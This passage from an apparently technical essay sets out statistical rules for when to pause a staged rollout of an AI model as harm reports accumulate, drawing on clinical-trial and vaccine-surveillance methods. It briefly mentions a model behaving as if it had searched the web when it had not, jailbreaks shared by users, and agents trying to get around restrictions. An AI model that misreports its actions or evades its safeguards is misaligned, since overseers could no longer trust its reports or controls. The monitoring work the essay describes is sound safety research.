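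The bar changes differently over time for smaller harms. If the team is looking for a 30% increase, a constant likelihood-ratio threshold of 5 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.4 at the first look and 1.9 at the last, so the bar falls slightly. This helps to explain why O'Brien–Fleming sets such a low bar late in the rollout. Its last threshold, 65 reports, is about 140 times as probable from a safe model as from one that is twice as harmful, but about 8 times as probable under a 30% increase as under no increase.

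### How much use lies ahead

Withdrawing a model has larger consequences the earlier it happens, whether the model is harmful or safe. If the model is twice as harmful as its predecessor, withdrawing it at the first look prevents 40 extra reports of serious harm over the rest of the rollout, while withdrawing it at the fourth prevents only 10. If the model is safe, users lose four batches of benefit when it is withdrawn at the first look and one when it is withdrawn at the fourth. The harm prevented and the benefit lost shrink at the same rate, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on how much use remains.

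It does change the value of learning more. The statistician Francis Anscombe modelled this in 1963. In his model, a fixed number of patients, called the horizon, need one of two drugs. During a trial, half the patients receive each drug, and afterwards everyone else receives the one that looks better. A longer trial gives the worse drug to more of the patients in it, but makes it less likely that all the later patients receive that drug too. The best stopping rule minimises the total loss to patients. Unlike the spending functions that Silva and colleagues optimised, it has no preset false-alarm rate.

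Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, calculated that rule. They found that one curve works for every horizon if time is measured as the share of the total information the patients could provide. Anscombe had suggested a simple approximation, stopping when the one-sided p-value falls to half that share. In their comparisons, the best rule's expected loss was 94% to 100% of the loss under Anscombe's approximation.

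An earlier paper, *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials* (Chernoff, 1967), describes a situation closer to a frontier model release. Doctors know how well the old drug works and give everyone the new one until the data show it to be worse, then return to the old drug for good. The table compares the z-scores at which each rule stops, with the five-look O'Brien–Fleming boundary extended to the same points.

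| Share of total information | Anscombe's trial, best rule | New drug against a known one | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.05 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.08 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |

Under both horizon models, the bar is highest at the start and falls over time. At the start, almost all patients are still to be treated, so a wrong and final choice would affect them, and more data could still help them. By the end, no patients are left to benefit from more data, so doctors should act on their best guess. But the bar is far lower than O'Brien–Fleming's throughout. Halfway through, Chernoff's rule would drop the new drug at a one-sided p-value of 0.29.

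A release team doesn't know how much use a model will eventually get, but Chernoff found that this matters surprisingly little, because the best rule depends mainly on the logarithm of total use. He considered how many failures in a row should make doctors abandon a new drug. If the old drug works half the time, his two approximations give 20 and 28 failures when a million patients will be treated, and 33 and 46 when ten billion will be.

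Suppose the five looks in the example rollout cover the first 1% of the model's lifetime use. Chernoff's approximation then gives a z-score of about 2.65 (19 reports) at the first look and 2.05 (65 reports) at the last. O'Brien–Fleming requires 25 reports at the first look and 65 at the last. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Chernoff's figures depend on assuming that the team has no prior view of whether the new model is better or worse, and that fewer reports are the new model's only possible benefit.

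Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, replaced the fixed horizon with a random one, which ends when, for example, a better drug arrives. Frontier models often have similarly unpredictable lifetimes. In one version, the chance of a replacement arriving soon stays the same however long the drug has been in use, and doctors know how much the two drugs differ but not which is better. The best rule is then a fixed ceiling on the running total, which is the O'Brien–Fleming shape. But the ceiling, calculated from their formula, is at most 0.85 on the scale where O'Brien–Fleming's is 2.04, if the planned total equals the expected horizon.

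They also solved a case in which the longer a drug has been in use, the longer it is expected to remain in use. Expected future use then grows in proportion to the evidence, counting the prior as part of the evidence, and the best rule stops at the same updated probability throughout. The declining bar in Anscombe's model therefore depends on future use shrinking relative to what doctors already know.

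### Final and reversible pauses

These models assume that stopping is final. Chernoff and Petkau note that the problem becomes more complex if doctors can reopen the experiment, just as a release team can resume a release after a pause.

The rollout shows how much this matters. Suppose a harmful model does 20 units of damage per batch of use, and the loss of a safe model costs users 1 unit per batch. At the first look there are 17 reports, the probability of harm is 5.7%, and four batches remain. The expected losses are:

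- 3.8 units if the team withdraws the model for good.
- 1.7 units if it continues for one more batch, then withdraws the model for good if the total has reached 32 reports.
- 0.9 units if it pauses for the length of one batch and an investigation settles the question in that time.

If withdrawal were the only option, the team should therefore wait for more data. The best rule would require 19 reports at the first look instead of 17, then 33, 47 and 61 at the next three. These counts correspond to z-scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3, so the bar is much flatter than the one for a reversible pause. If a hundred batches of use remained instead of five, the first threshold would rise to about 24 reports.

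The higher thresholds reflect option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Option value favours the action that is easier to undo, which means continuing when withdrawal is final and pausing when a pause is reversible but the harm is not.

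A reversible pause has this advantage only if late reports or an investigation teach the team something. Otherwise the team would end the pause with the same 17 reports and the same reason not to resume. If the investigation took as long as two batches of use, the expected loss from pausing would be 1.9 units, slightly more than from continuing for another batch. A team that can investigate quickly should therefore set a lower early bar than one that can't.

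A pause can also become harder to reverse as users come to depend on the new model, because it could then do damage that resuming the service wouldn't repair. A false pause would then harm each user more, which is a reason to set a lower bar for evidence early than late.

Some harms also become harder to prevent as the rollout continues, such as when people copy a dangerous capability into other systems. For these harms, the team should act on weaker evidence early, while a pause can still prevent most of the damage. A harm's permanence alone is no reason to raise or lower the bar over time if a pause can prevent the harm equally well at any point.

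### Learning by waiting or by use

Economists have studied a related question, which is how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption. In their model, a new technology can replace an old one in many sectors of the economy. It grows more productive faster, but it may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt it only when

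gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. If η is zero, the right side is zero and there is no reason to wait. Otherwise, each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should adopt. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster seems unlikely.

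The model also implies that if the potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology should usually be adopted more slowly, because damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long future benefits. If this applies to successive AI models, a large gain in capability is a reason for smaller first steps, even though it makes each day of delay seem to sacrifice more.

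Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters. In its two-period model, society learns about harm by adopting the technology. If society adopts a harmful technology at 30% of full scale in the first period, it has a 30% chance of discovering the harm before the second.

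Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If adoption is reversible and reveals harm, that limit rises to 40%, calculated directly from Gans's payoffs without discounting. Between the two limits, society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it can then drop the technology if it proves harmful and keep it if not.

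The result is more mixed when adoption is irreversible, because the chance to learn reduces early adoption for optimists but increases it for some pessimists. At a 20% probability of harm, society should adopt at about two thirds of full scale in the first period, whereas without learning it should adopt fully. At 27%, it should adopt at about 45%, although without learning it shouldn't adopt at all.

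Gans's assumption fits reports of harm from a released model, since a model without users generates none. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits harms that researchers can discover in a laboratory, or that emerge slowly among existing users. But Gans's model probably overstates how widely a popular AI model must be released for people to learn about its harms. In Gans's model, adoption at 1% of full scale has only a 1% chance of revealing harm. If a frontier model has 100 million potential users, 1% is a million people, which may be enough to reveal a doubling of a fairly common harm within days. For much rarer harms, the argument for wider use is stronger, but so is the concern about the damage wider use might cause.

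In "The right way to regulate AI", a commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments, to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. This supports letting a small release stage continue through weak early signals, because a pause would cut off the evidence, but it doesn't support expanding the release.

### What a small first stage changes

Suppose the rollout starts with 1% of users, and a safe model produces one report of serious harm a day at that scale. The first look then comes after ten days. If the new model is twice as harmful as that, each week of waiting leads to 7 extra reports at 1% of users, 70 at 10% and 700 at full release.

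These figures don't justify more patience at the start, because a false pause also does a hundredth as much harm at 1% of users as at full release, so the ratio between the harm of pausing wrongly and the harm of waiting doesn't change. Gathering evidence from use also puts just as many people at risk at a small stage, since ten more expected reports require the same number of conversations whether they arrive over ten days or within hours.

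Keeping the release at a small stage does limit the harm that can occur while the team waits. The team can use a few days to collect late reports, check whether the 17 it already has are genuine and run laboratory tests. With a 5.7% probability of a doubling, waiting a week at 1% of users would lead to 0.4 extra reports on average. If the team expands to 10% before waiting, it should expect 4.

Expansion also speeds up the remaining looks. At 10% of users, a safe model would produce ten reports a day, so the last four looks would come on consecutive days. If each report takes a week to verify, all four looks would be over before the team had verified a single report from the new stage. Even a carefully chosen boundary for those looks would then be of little use. The team has to use evidence from the first stage to decide whether to expand, or expand in smaller steps.

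*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies rules for the size of such steps. Its model includes learning from both use and the passage of time. Some side effects may become visible only after both wide use and a long wait. A company chooses how fast to scale up a technology and can't reverse an increase. It may know more than the regulator, gain more than society if the technology is good, or bear less of the harm if it is bad.

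They prove that the best worst-case policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. A company that moves more slowly than the limit does so because it sees value in waiting, and in their model this caution never leaves society worse off. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both has this worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

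Use can't fall in this model, so the model applies to expanding a release and not to pausing one. Many early signals justify neither a pause nor an expansion, and a cap lets the team keep learning from current users. A somewhat higher bar for pausing is therefore reasonable in the first stage if reports are slow or unreliable, as long as the team doesn't expand the release while it waits.

### Belief before the release

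A strong prior belief that the new model is safe can also make the bar high early on, because early data have to outweigh that belief. *Comparison of Bayesian with group sequential methods for monitoring clinical trials* (1989) found that stopping rules based on a prior can resemble either Pocock's or O'Brien–Fleming's, depending on the prior. In its examples, the boundaries of the prior-based rules fell faster than Pocock's but more slowly than O'Brien–Fleming's.

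In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020) worked out which priors match the two boundaries. Their rule stops a five-look trial when the probability that the treatment works reaches a threshold, which is the same at every look and set to give a 2.5% false-positive rate. The prior is a bell curve, and its weight is the amount of trial data that would be equally informative.

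| Weight of the prior | Prior average effect | Probability required to stop | z-score at first look | z-score at last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.2% | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| A twentieth of the trial | Zero | 98.9% | 2.55 | 2.34 |
| A tenth of the trial | Zero | 98.6% | 2.68 | 2.29 |
| Twice the trial | Slightly negative | 60.6% | 4.43 | 2.05 |

With no prior information, the rule is the same as Pocock's. It matches O'Brien–Fleming only if the prior carries twice as much weight as all the data the trial will collect. Stallard and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that anyone with such a negative view of a treatment would run the trial.

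A pessimistic prior about a drug's benefit corresponds to an optimistic prior about a model's safety, which is much easier to imagine in a team about to release a model. But the optimism would have to be very strong. In the rollout, the matching prior has the weight of 100 expected reports of serious harm. The team would have to expect about 11% fewer reports than from the previous model, be 95% sure that the true figure lay between 31% fewer and 8% more, and consider a doubling practically impossible.

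Testing before release is unlikely to justify that much confidence. If the previous model drew one serious report per 100,000 conversations, the developer would need the equivalent of 10 million realistic test conversations. Even then, testers may not use the model as the public will. Kaur's calculations show that tests with no failures quickly lose their value when failures are rare.

A developer's past releases could add to its confidence, but there are usually few. Suppose it has released ten models and none was twice as harmful as its predecessor. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, then gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next one will be. Two failed attacks of the highly informative kind that Kaur describes could reduce that estimate to about 0.1%, but only for the types of harm they test.

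Each tenfold reduction in the odds of a doubling adds about three reports to the threshold at every look. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, and the same 20-to-1 cost ratio, the first threshold rises from 17 reports to 21 and the last from 75 to 78. The z-score threshold then goes from 3.5 at the first look to 4.0 at the last, so the bar is higher and flatter than with the 1% prior, but still slightly easier to meet early. Only confidence that the model is very similar to its predecessor, or a little safer, produces a slope like O'Brien–Fleming's.

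If confidence in the model's safety is misplaced and the model is actually twice as harmful, O'Brien–Fleming's threshold of 25 reports detects this at the first look only 16% of the time, compared with 78% for a threshold of 17.

### Forces and directions

The table shows how each force changes the bar for pausing, all else being equal. "Towards" describes a change in the bar's slope, which alone may not determine its final shape.

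| Force | Effect on the bar | Direction in p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a large harm at a constant, moderate likelihood ratio | The required surplus grows quickly with use | Easy-early |
| Search for a small harm at a constant, moderate likelihood ratio | The required surplus grows slowly with use | Mildly hard-early |
| Less use ahead | Both losses shrink equally | None by itself |
| Final withdrawal as the only option | More data are worth waiting for early on | Towards hard-early |
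| A pause with a quick investigation | Waiting for more use has less value | Away from hard-early |
| Users' growing dependence on the model | Later false pauses cost more per user | Towards easy-early |
| Harm that later pauses can't prevent | Early pauses prevent more | Towards easy-early |
| A small first stage with slow or unreliable reports | A short wait is cheap if the team doesn't expand | Briefly towards hard-early |
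| A low prior probability of a large harm | The threshold rises by the same number of reports at every look | Higher and flatter |
| Strong confidence that any increase in harm is small | Early surpluses count for less | Hard-early |

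## What harm data from a released model can show

The rollout example has so far assumed that every report is genuine and arrives immediately, and that the team knows how many reports a safe model would produce. Real releases rarely meet these conditions. Some of the resulting errors are largest in the first days and others grow as the release expands, so they affect how much a team should trust early evidence.

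### What to count

A release team most wants to prevent harm to people, such as deaths or thefts, but confirming that a model contributed to such harm can take months. An automatic classifier can flag a harmful answer within seconds, although many flagged answers may hurt nobody. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed injuries | Weeks to months | Few cases, and investigators may never trace some to the model |
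| User reports | Hours to weeks | They depend on who complains and how easy it is |
| Incidents found in logs | Days | They cover only logged use and need human review |
| Classifier flags | Seconds to hours | They measure answers, not injuries |
| Near misses, such as blocked attempts at misuse | Seconds to days | Their relation to actual harm is uncertain |

The injuries and incidents that become public are a small and unusual sample of all harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route from a harm to a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and accepted as within its scope. If half of all cases passed each filter, 1 in 64 would reach the database. Shocking, novel and obviously AI-related cases pass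 most easily. Slow harms may never enter the funnel. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, which allows a direct test of media-based counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with a database built largely on news stories. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant relationship.

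A developer's own counts can also mislead because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, figures such as the number of banned accounts rise when a company invests more in detection. If a team improves its classifier halfway through a rollout, it will see more flags from the same behaviour.

The remedy is to fix the measuring procedure in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wrote grading instructions for each kind and had a language model apply the same instructions to conversations from before and after a release, covering about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in total. Tracking 20 categories creates 20 chances of a false alarm. The data also left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from outside developers' software, channels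 that a person planning serious misuse might well choose.

A fixed classifier can still mislead if the share of its flags that are genuine differs between models. If both models draw 200 flags, but 10% are genuine for the old model and 20% for the new one, the new model has twice as many genuine flags. A team whose pausing rule counts flags should therefore check a random sample of each model's flags by hand.

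### The missing control group

The team needs a comparison to know whether 17 reports is a lot. A clinical trial gets one from its randomised control group, but a model that everyone uses has no such group.

The easiest substitute is a historical rate. In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested this method on vaccines in four large US databases. They chose 93 health outcomes that no vaccine in the study could plausibly cause, and compared their rates after vaccination with rates from the year before. Depending on the vaccine and database, the method wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of these outcomes. But when they added artificial cases that raised the risk by 50% to 300%, it missed at most 20% of the outcomes.

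Li and colleagues used the false signals to correct the method, which brought the false-alarm rate down to its intended level but made the method miss more real harms. A release team could similarly track complaints that the new model can't have caused, such as billing problems. If those complaints rise by 30%, users are probably reporting more of everything. The team should then expect about 13 reports from a safe model at the first look instead of 10, which lowers the z-score of 17 reports from 2.2 to 1.1.

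The previous model's recent rate is a better baseline, but it also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's life than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

To compare both models on the same users, Williams and colleagues also took conversations with the old model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of the resulting forecasts as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times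 as high. An error that large would hide the doubling that the team in the rollout is looking for. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and they expect to reduce those differences.

The strongest comparison is with a holdback, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old model. Both groups experience the same news, the same season and the same reporting button. A staged rollout provides this control at the start with almost no extra work. If the developer picks the first 1% of users at random, the other 99% form a control group 99 times as large, and chance variation in their reports adds almost no noise. By the time half the users have the new model, the two groups are the same size, and 17 reports against 10 gives a z-score of only 1.3. At full release, no control group remains unless the developer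 keeps some users on the old model.

If a release starts with a randomly chosen group of users, the team can compare their rate of harm with that of users who don't yet have the model. At full release, the team has to compare the new rate with one from before the release. A signal from the randomised stage therefore deserves more trust than an equally large one at full release, which partly reverses the usual argument for distrusting early data. This advantage disappears if the first users are volunteers, because enthusiasts may use a model differently from other users.

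A holdback works poorly for some kinds of misuse. The victim of a cyberattack belongs to neither group, so the team can count the attack only after tracing it to a session. An attacker assigned to the old model can also open another account to get the new one, which makes the new model look more harmful even if total harm stays the same.

### Choosing a clock

A release has no natural planned total from which to calculate an information fraction. The team can choose one, such as the 50 expected reports in the rollout, but a boundary that has spent its false-alarm budget by then has nothing left for later use. (Anytime-valid tests, whose false-alarm guarantee holds however long monitoring lasts, don't need a planned total.)

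The team also has to choose how to measure progress through the rollout. Calendar time is the simplest measure, but use grows in jumps. With ten days at 1% of users and four at 10%, the rollout's five looks take 14 days. At the first look, on day 10, 71% of the planned time has passed but only 20% of the evidence is in. An O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function based on calendar time would set the first threshold at 18 reports, instead of about 25 if it were based on the share of evidence collected. The team would unintentionally lose most of the extra strictness that the boundary is meant to apply to early looks.

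Counting reports per session corrects for growth in use but treats all sessions alike. Suppose the old model drew one serious report per 100,000 ordinary chats and ten per 100,000 sessions in which it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. If 10% of sessions are agent sessions, a new model with the same rates produces 19 reports per million sessions. If that share rises to 30%, it produces 37, so reports per session nearly double only because use has changed.

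A clock based on expected events avoids that mistake. The team multiplies the number of sessions of each kind by the old model's event rate for that kind, then adds the results. This is the best of the three clocks for a pause rule because each unit represents the same amount of evidence. It does not work for abilities the old model lacked, because they have no earlier rate.

Whichever clock the team uses, the cumulative total can mislead if the harm rate changes partway through. Suppose the new model performs exactly like the old one for four looks, with 40 reports, and then users share a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats its safeguards. In the last batch, 20 reports arrive instead of the expected 10. The total of 60 is below the 65 that O'Brien–Fleming requires, although the last batch alone has a z-score of 3.2. Excess reports from before a repair can also trigger a pause of a model that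 is now safe. After any substantial change to the model, its safeguards or its users, the team should look at the new data separately as well as at the total.

### Reports that arrive late

The more slowly reports arrive, the more an early look understates harm. *Surveillance of severe acute respiratory infections using ICD-10 diagnosis codes* measured this delay in Danish hospital data. One day after the end of a week, the records contained 41% to 62% of the admissions eventually recorded for that week. After eight days they contained 87% to 93%, and after 29 days 96% to 99%.

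Delays for AI incidents vary much more. In the news-based data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Delays can occur even when the law requires companies to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. The 15-day limit is longer than the whole example rollout.

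Expanding the rollout widens the gap because most of the use is then recent. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City* found a median lag of five days between diagnosis and arrival at the city's health department. If reports about the model also take five days, then by day 14 of the rollout a safe model would have had enough use to produce all 50 expected reports, but only nine would have arrived. A model twice as harmful would have 18, and comparing that with 50 would make it look much safer than the safe model.

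If the team corrects for the delay by comparing the 18 reports with the nine expected from the first nine days of use, the z-score is 3.0. The clock should then also be set to 9 out of 50. New York's health department instead re-analysed the same four weeks on later Mondays, as more cases arrived. Each repeat counts as another look, though, so it uses up some of the false-alarm budget.

Any correction for delays requires an estimate of how complete the data are. The Korean vaccine study that made this correction based its estimate on the earlier period in which records had arrived faster, which raised the number of expected cases and so reduced false signals. A release team that considers missed harm the worse error has reason to assume that records arrive more slowly.

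When the comparison is a known baseline, late reports can only add to the count, unless reviewers later reject some of the early ones. In CAST, late events could weaken the early signal because they could occur in either group. Reporting delay is therefore a reason to correct the expected count in a rollout, but it doesn't support a higher bar for early evidence.

While teams wait for real outcomes, they often monitor substitutes that are available sooner. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this approach on about 590,000 online purchases, where fraud may come to light only weeks later. Three monitors tracked changes in the purchases' features, in a fraud model's scores and in the model's uncertainty. Combined, they detected the change in all five test periods when Solozobov altered the features, but in none when only the fraud labels changed, even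 though the recorded fraud rate then fell as low as 0.2%.

The experiment's design guaranteed that second result, because the monitors had no access to the labels, but the result still applies to a release. If the same requests begin to lead to more injuries, a monitor that tracks only prompts won't detect the change, though it can detect new kinds of requests. The team therefore needs regular checks against confirmed outcomes, even if only for a small sample.

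### What zero reports can rule out

The absence of harm is also evidence. If each use causes harm with probability p, the chance that n independent uses cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n uses with no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

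AdvBench, a benchmark that Kaur uses as an example, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes all of them could still fail on as many as one in about 175 similar prompts. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million uses takes about three million uses without that harm.

A popular model may reach three million uses within hours, but the rule works only if someone would have noticed any harm. If the team detects one case in ten, it needs 30 million uses. The uses must also be independent and typical of later ones, and a first week without detected harm is weak evidence about what attackers who haven't yet tried the model will do.

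Harm concentrated in a small group is harder still to detect. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) simulated a monitor that had to decide whether each group's harm rate was above or below 15%. They varied the size of the smallest group, how far the harm rate was from 15%, and the share of outcomes the monitor could observe. The monitor decided reliably within 20,000 cases in only four of 18 settings. If a group makes up 2% of cases and half of all outcomes go unrecorded, 20,000 cases provide only 200 usable outcomes from that group. A harm rate of 12.5% would mean about 25 harms and a rate of 17.5% about 35, and chance variation can easily hide a difference that small.

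### When the first event is the disaster

For some harms, the first event is already the loss the team wanted to prevent. If a model helps someone release a deadly pathogen, a rule that pauses at the first case acts too late, and so does an O'Brien–Fleming rule that waits for 25 cases. Changing the boundary's shape can't fix this, so the rule has to use precursors (warning events that come before the harm) or tests of whether the model could cause the harm.

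Precursors might include blocked requests for pathogen instructions, partly correct answers to such requests, or an agent's attempts to get around its restrictions. They are more common than disasters, so a team can count them and apply an ordinary stopping boundary. But a rise in precursors may not mean that a disaster is more likely. Blocked requests may double because twice as many people are trying, or only because the filter has improved.

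A precursor must also reach the team before the harm occurs. As *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* points out, an indicator that runs two weeks ahead but takes a week to appear in the data gives only one week's warning.

Capability tests can be run before anyone is exposed to the model, but their results may not show whether it is safe. Behera and Payal prove that if a safe system and a harmful one produce identical test records, any method that must approve or reject based only on those records will be wrong about one of the systems at least half the time. Tests may also miss dangers nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes basing release on the remaining probability of an unseen kind of failure, meaning one that existing safeguards wouldn't address. By the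 same logic, the first report of a new kind of failure during a rollout deserves more attention than another report of a familiar one.

### Forecasting the first failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from Anthropic, presents a way to measure how close a model is to a failure that hasn't happened yet. A model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses once might produce a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces the dangerous behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific dangerous answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, without waiting for the answer to appear.

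The method uses the most dangerous prompts in a test set to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a larger set. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, and they fit that curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 10,000 succeeds once in a thousand (10⁻³). A hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent, from −6 to −3. If the pattern continues, the exponent for a million prompts is −1.5, so the worst prompt will succeed about 3% of the time. Test results with no failures may therefore be enough to predict one soon after release.

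The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests on the worst prompt, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of those tests, while a simpler method did so in 72%. Forecasts this coarse can't detect a doubling of a common harm, but they can distinguish a one-in-a-billion danger from a one-in-a-thousand one.

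*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds some support. Its estimates from 30% of 7,725 prompts reliably forecast the chance of meeting a high-risk prompt in the other 70%. The 7,725 were 25 paraphrases each of 309 prompts, so the two parts may have been very similar.

The largest uncertainty is whether such forecasts hold for real attackers. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts a day.

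They also suggest using the method during a release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. A team could then pause when the forecast for the next stage passes a limit, before any disaster has occurred. In the first days, the forecast would rest on few prompts and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For a catastrophic harm, the team should allow for that error by pausing at a forecast well below the level it considers unacceptable, so the bar for pausing would be lowest early in the release, when the team has the least data.

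## Boundaries for monitoring that has no planned end

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary can end at a low bar only because the team fixes the last look in advance, and a released model has no natural last look. In the example rollout, the bar falls to a z-score of about 2 by the fifth look. If a team kept checking against that bar for as long as people used the model, it would eventually pause any safe model. If monitoring has no end, the bar therefore has to rise again at some point.

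Anytime-valid tests have such thresholds built in. They show what early bar a team gets if it doesn't commit to a last look.

### Wald's test as a fair bet

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and vaccine statisticians later borrowed it. If a safe model would have produced μ reports and the team has received c, the likelihood ratio for a doubling of harm is e^(−μ) × 2^c. Wald's test continues while this ratio stays between two limits. If the team accepts a 2.5% chance of a false pause and a 10% chance of missing a doubling, the limits are about 36 and 0.1. At the first look, 11 or fewer reports would take the ratio below 0.1, and the team could conclude that harm had not doubled. A safe model has a 70% chance of a count that low.

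A rule for pausing needs only the upper limit. The test can run forever without the lower one. An upper limit of 40 (1/0.025) keeps the chance of ever pausing a safe model to at most 2.5%. The proof uses a result about betting that Jean Ville published in 1939.

The likelihood ratio at any moment equals the money held by a gambler who started with 1 unit and bet that the new model is twice as harmful as the old one. Each report doubles the money. Between reports it shrinks steadily, by a factor of e^(−m) over a period of use in which a safe model would produce m reports on average. If the model is safe, the doublings multiply the money by e^m on average, which exactly cancels the shrinkage, so the bet is fair.

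Suppose the gambler now quits on reaching 40 units. Choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable for a gambler who can't see the future, so the average final sum is at most 1. If more than one gambler in 40 reached 40 units, their winnings alone would push the average above 1. Ville's inequality is the general result that a fair betting process starting at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α.

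| Look | Reports expected if safe | Reports that take the bet to 40 | z-score | Reports needed under O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 3.4 | 35 |
| 3 | 30 | 49 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 64 | 3.8 | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 78 | 4.0 | 65 |

The bet is easier to trigger than the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the first look, equally hard at the second, and harder at every later look. Measured in p-values, it sets a low bar for early evidence.

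The 17 reports at the first look bring the gambler's money to about 6. The reciprocal of the largest sum reached so far is a p-value that remains valid at any time, here about 0.17. The same reports had a p-value of 0.027 in a single planned test. The new p-value is larger because it allows for unlimited looks. For a team that looks only five times, the rule is much stricter than necessary, since it would pause fewer than 0.7% of safe models in those looks. The team should check after every report instead. If the model is twice as harmful as its predecessor, the gambler's money then typically reaches 40 after about 19 reports.

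It can never do so on fewer than six, because five doublings give only 32, whereas MaxSPRT without a minimum can signal on one.

In *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, Lindon and Kallus (2024) prove that this guarantee holds even when the rate of events rises and falls. They wanted to monitor crash reports and customer support calls at Netflix while the company tested product changes. Their test requires the total number of events expected so far, but not when those events were expected, so a staged rollout can speed up or slow down without affecting the test.

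### When the size of the harm is unknown

A bet on a doubling can lose money even when the model is harmful. If the new model multiplies harm by RR, the logarithm of the gambler's money changes on average by RR × ln 2 − 1 for each report expected from a safe model, which is positive only if RR is above 1.44. A model that causes 30% more harm than its predecessor therefore has at most about a one-in-three chance of ever triggering the rule.

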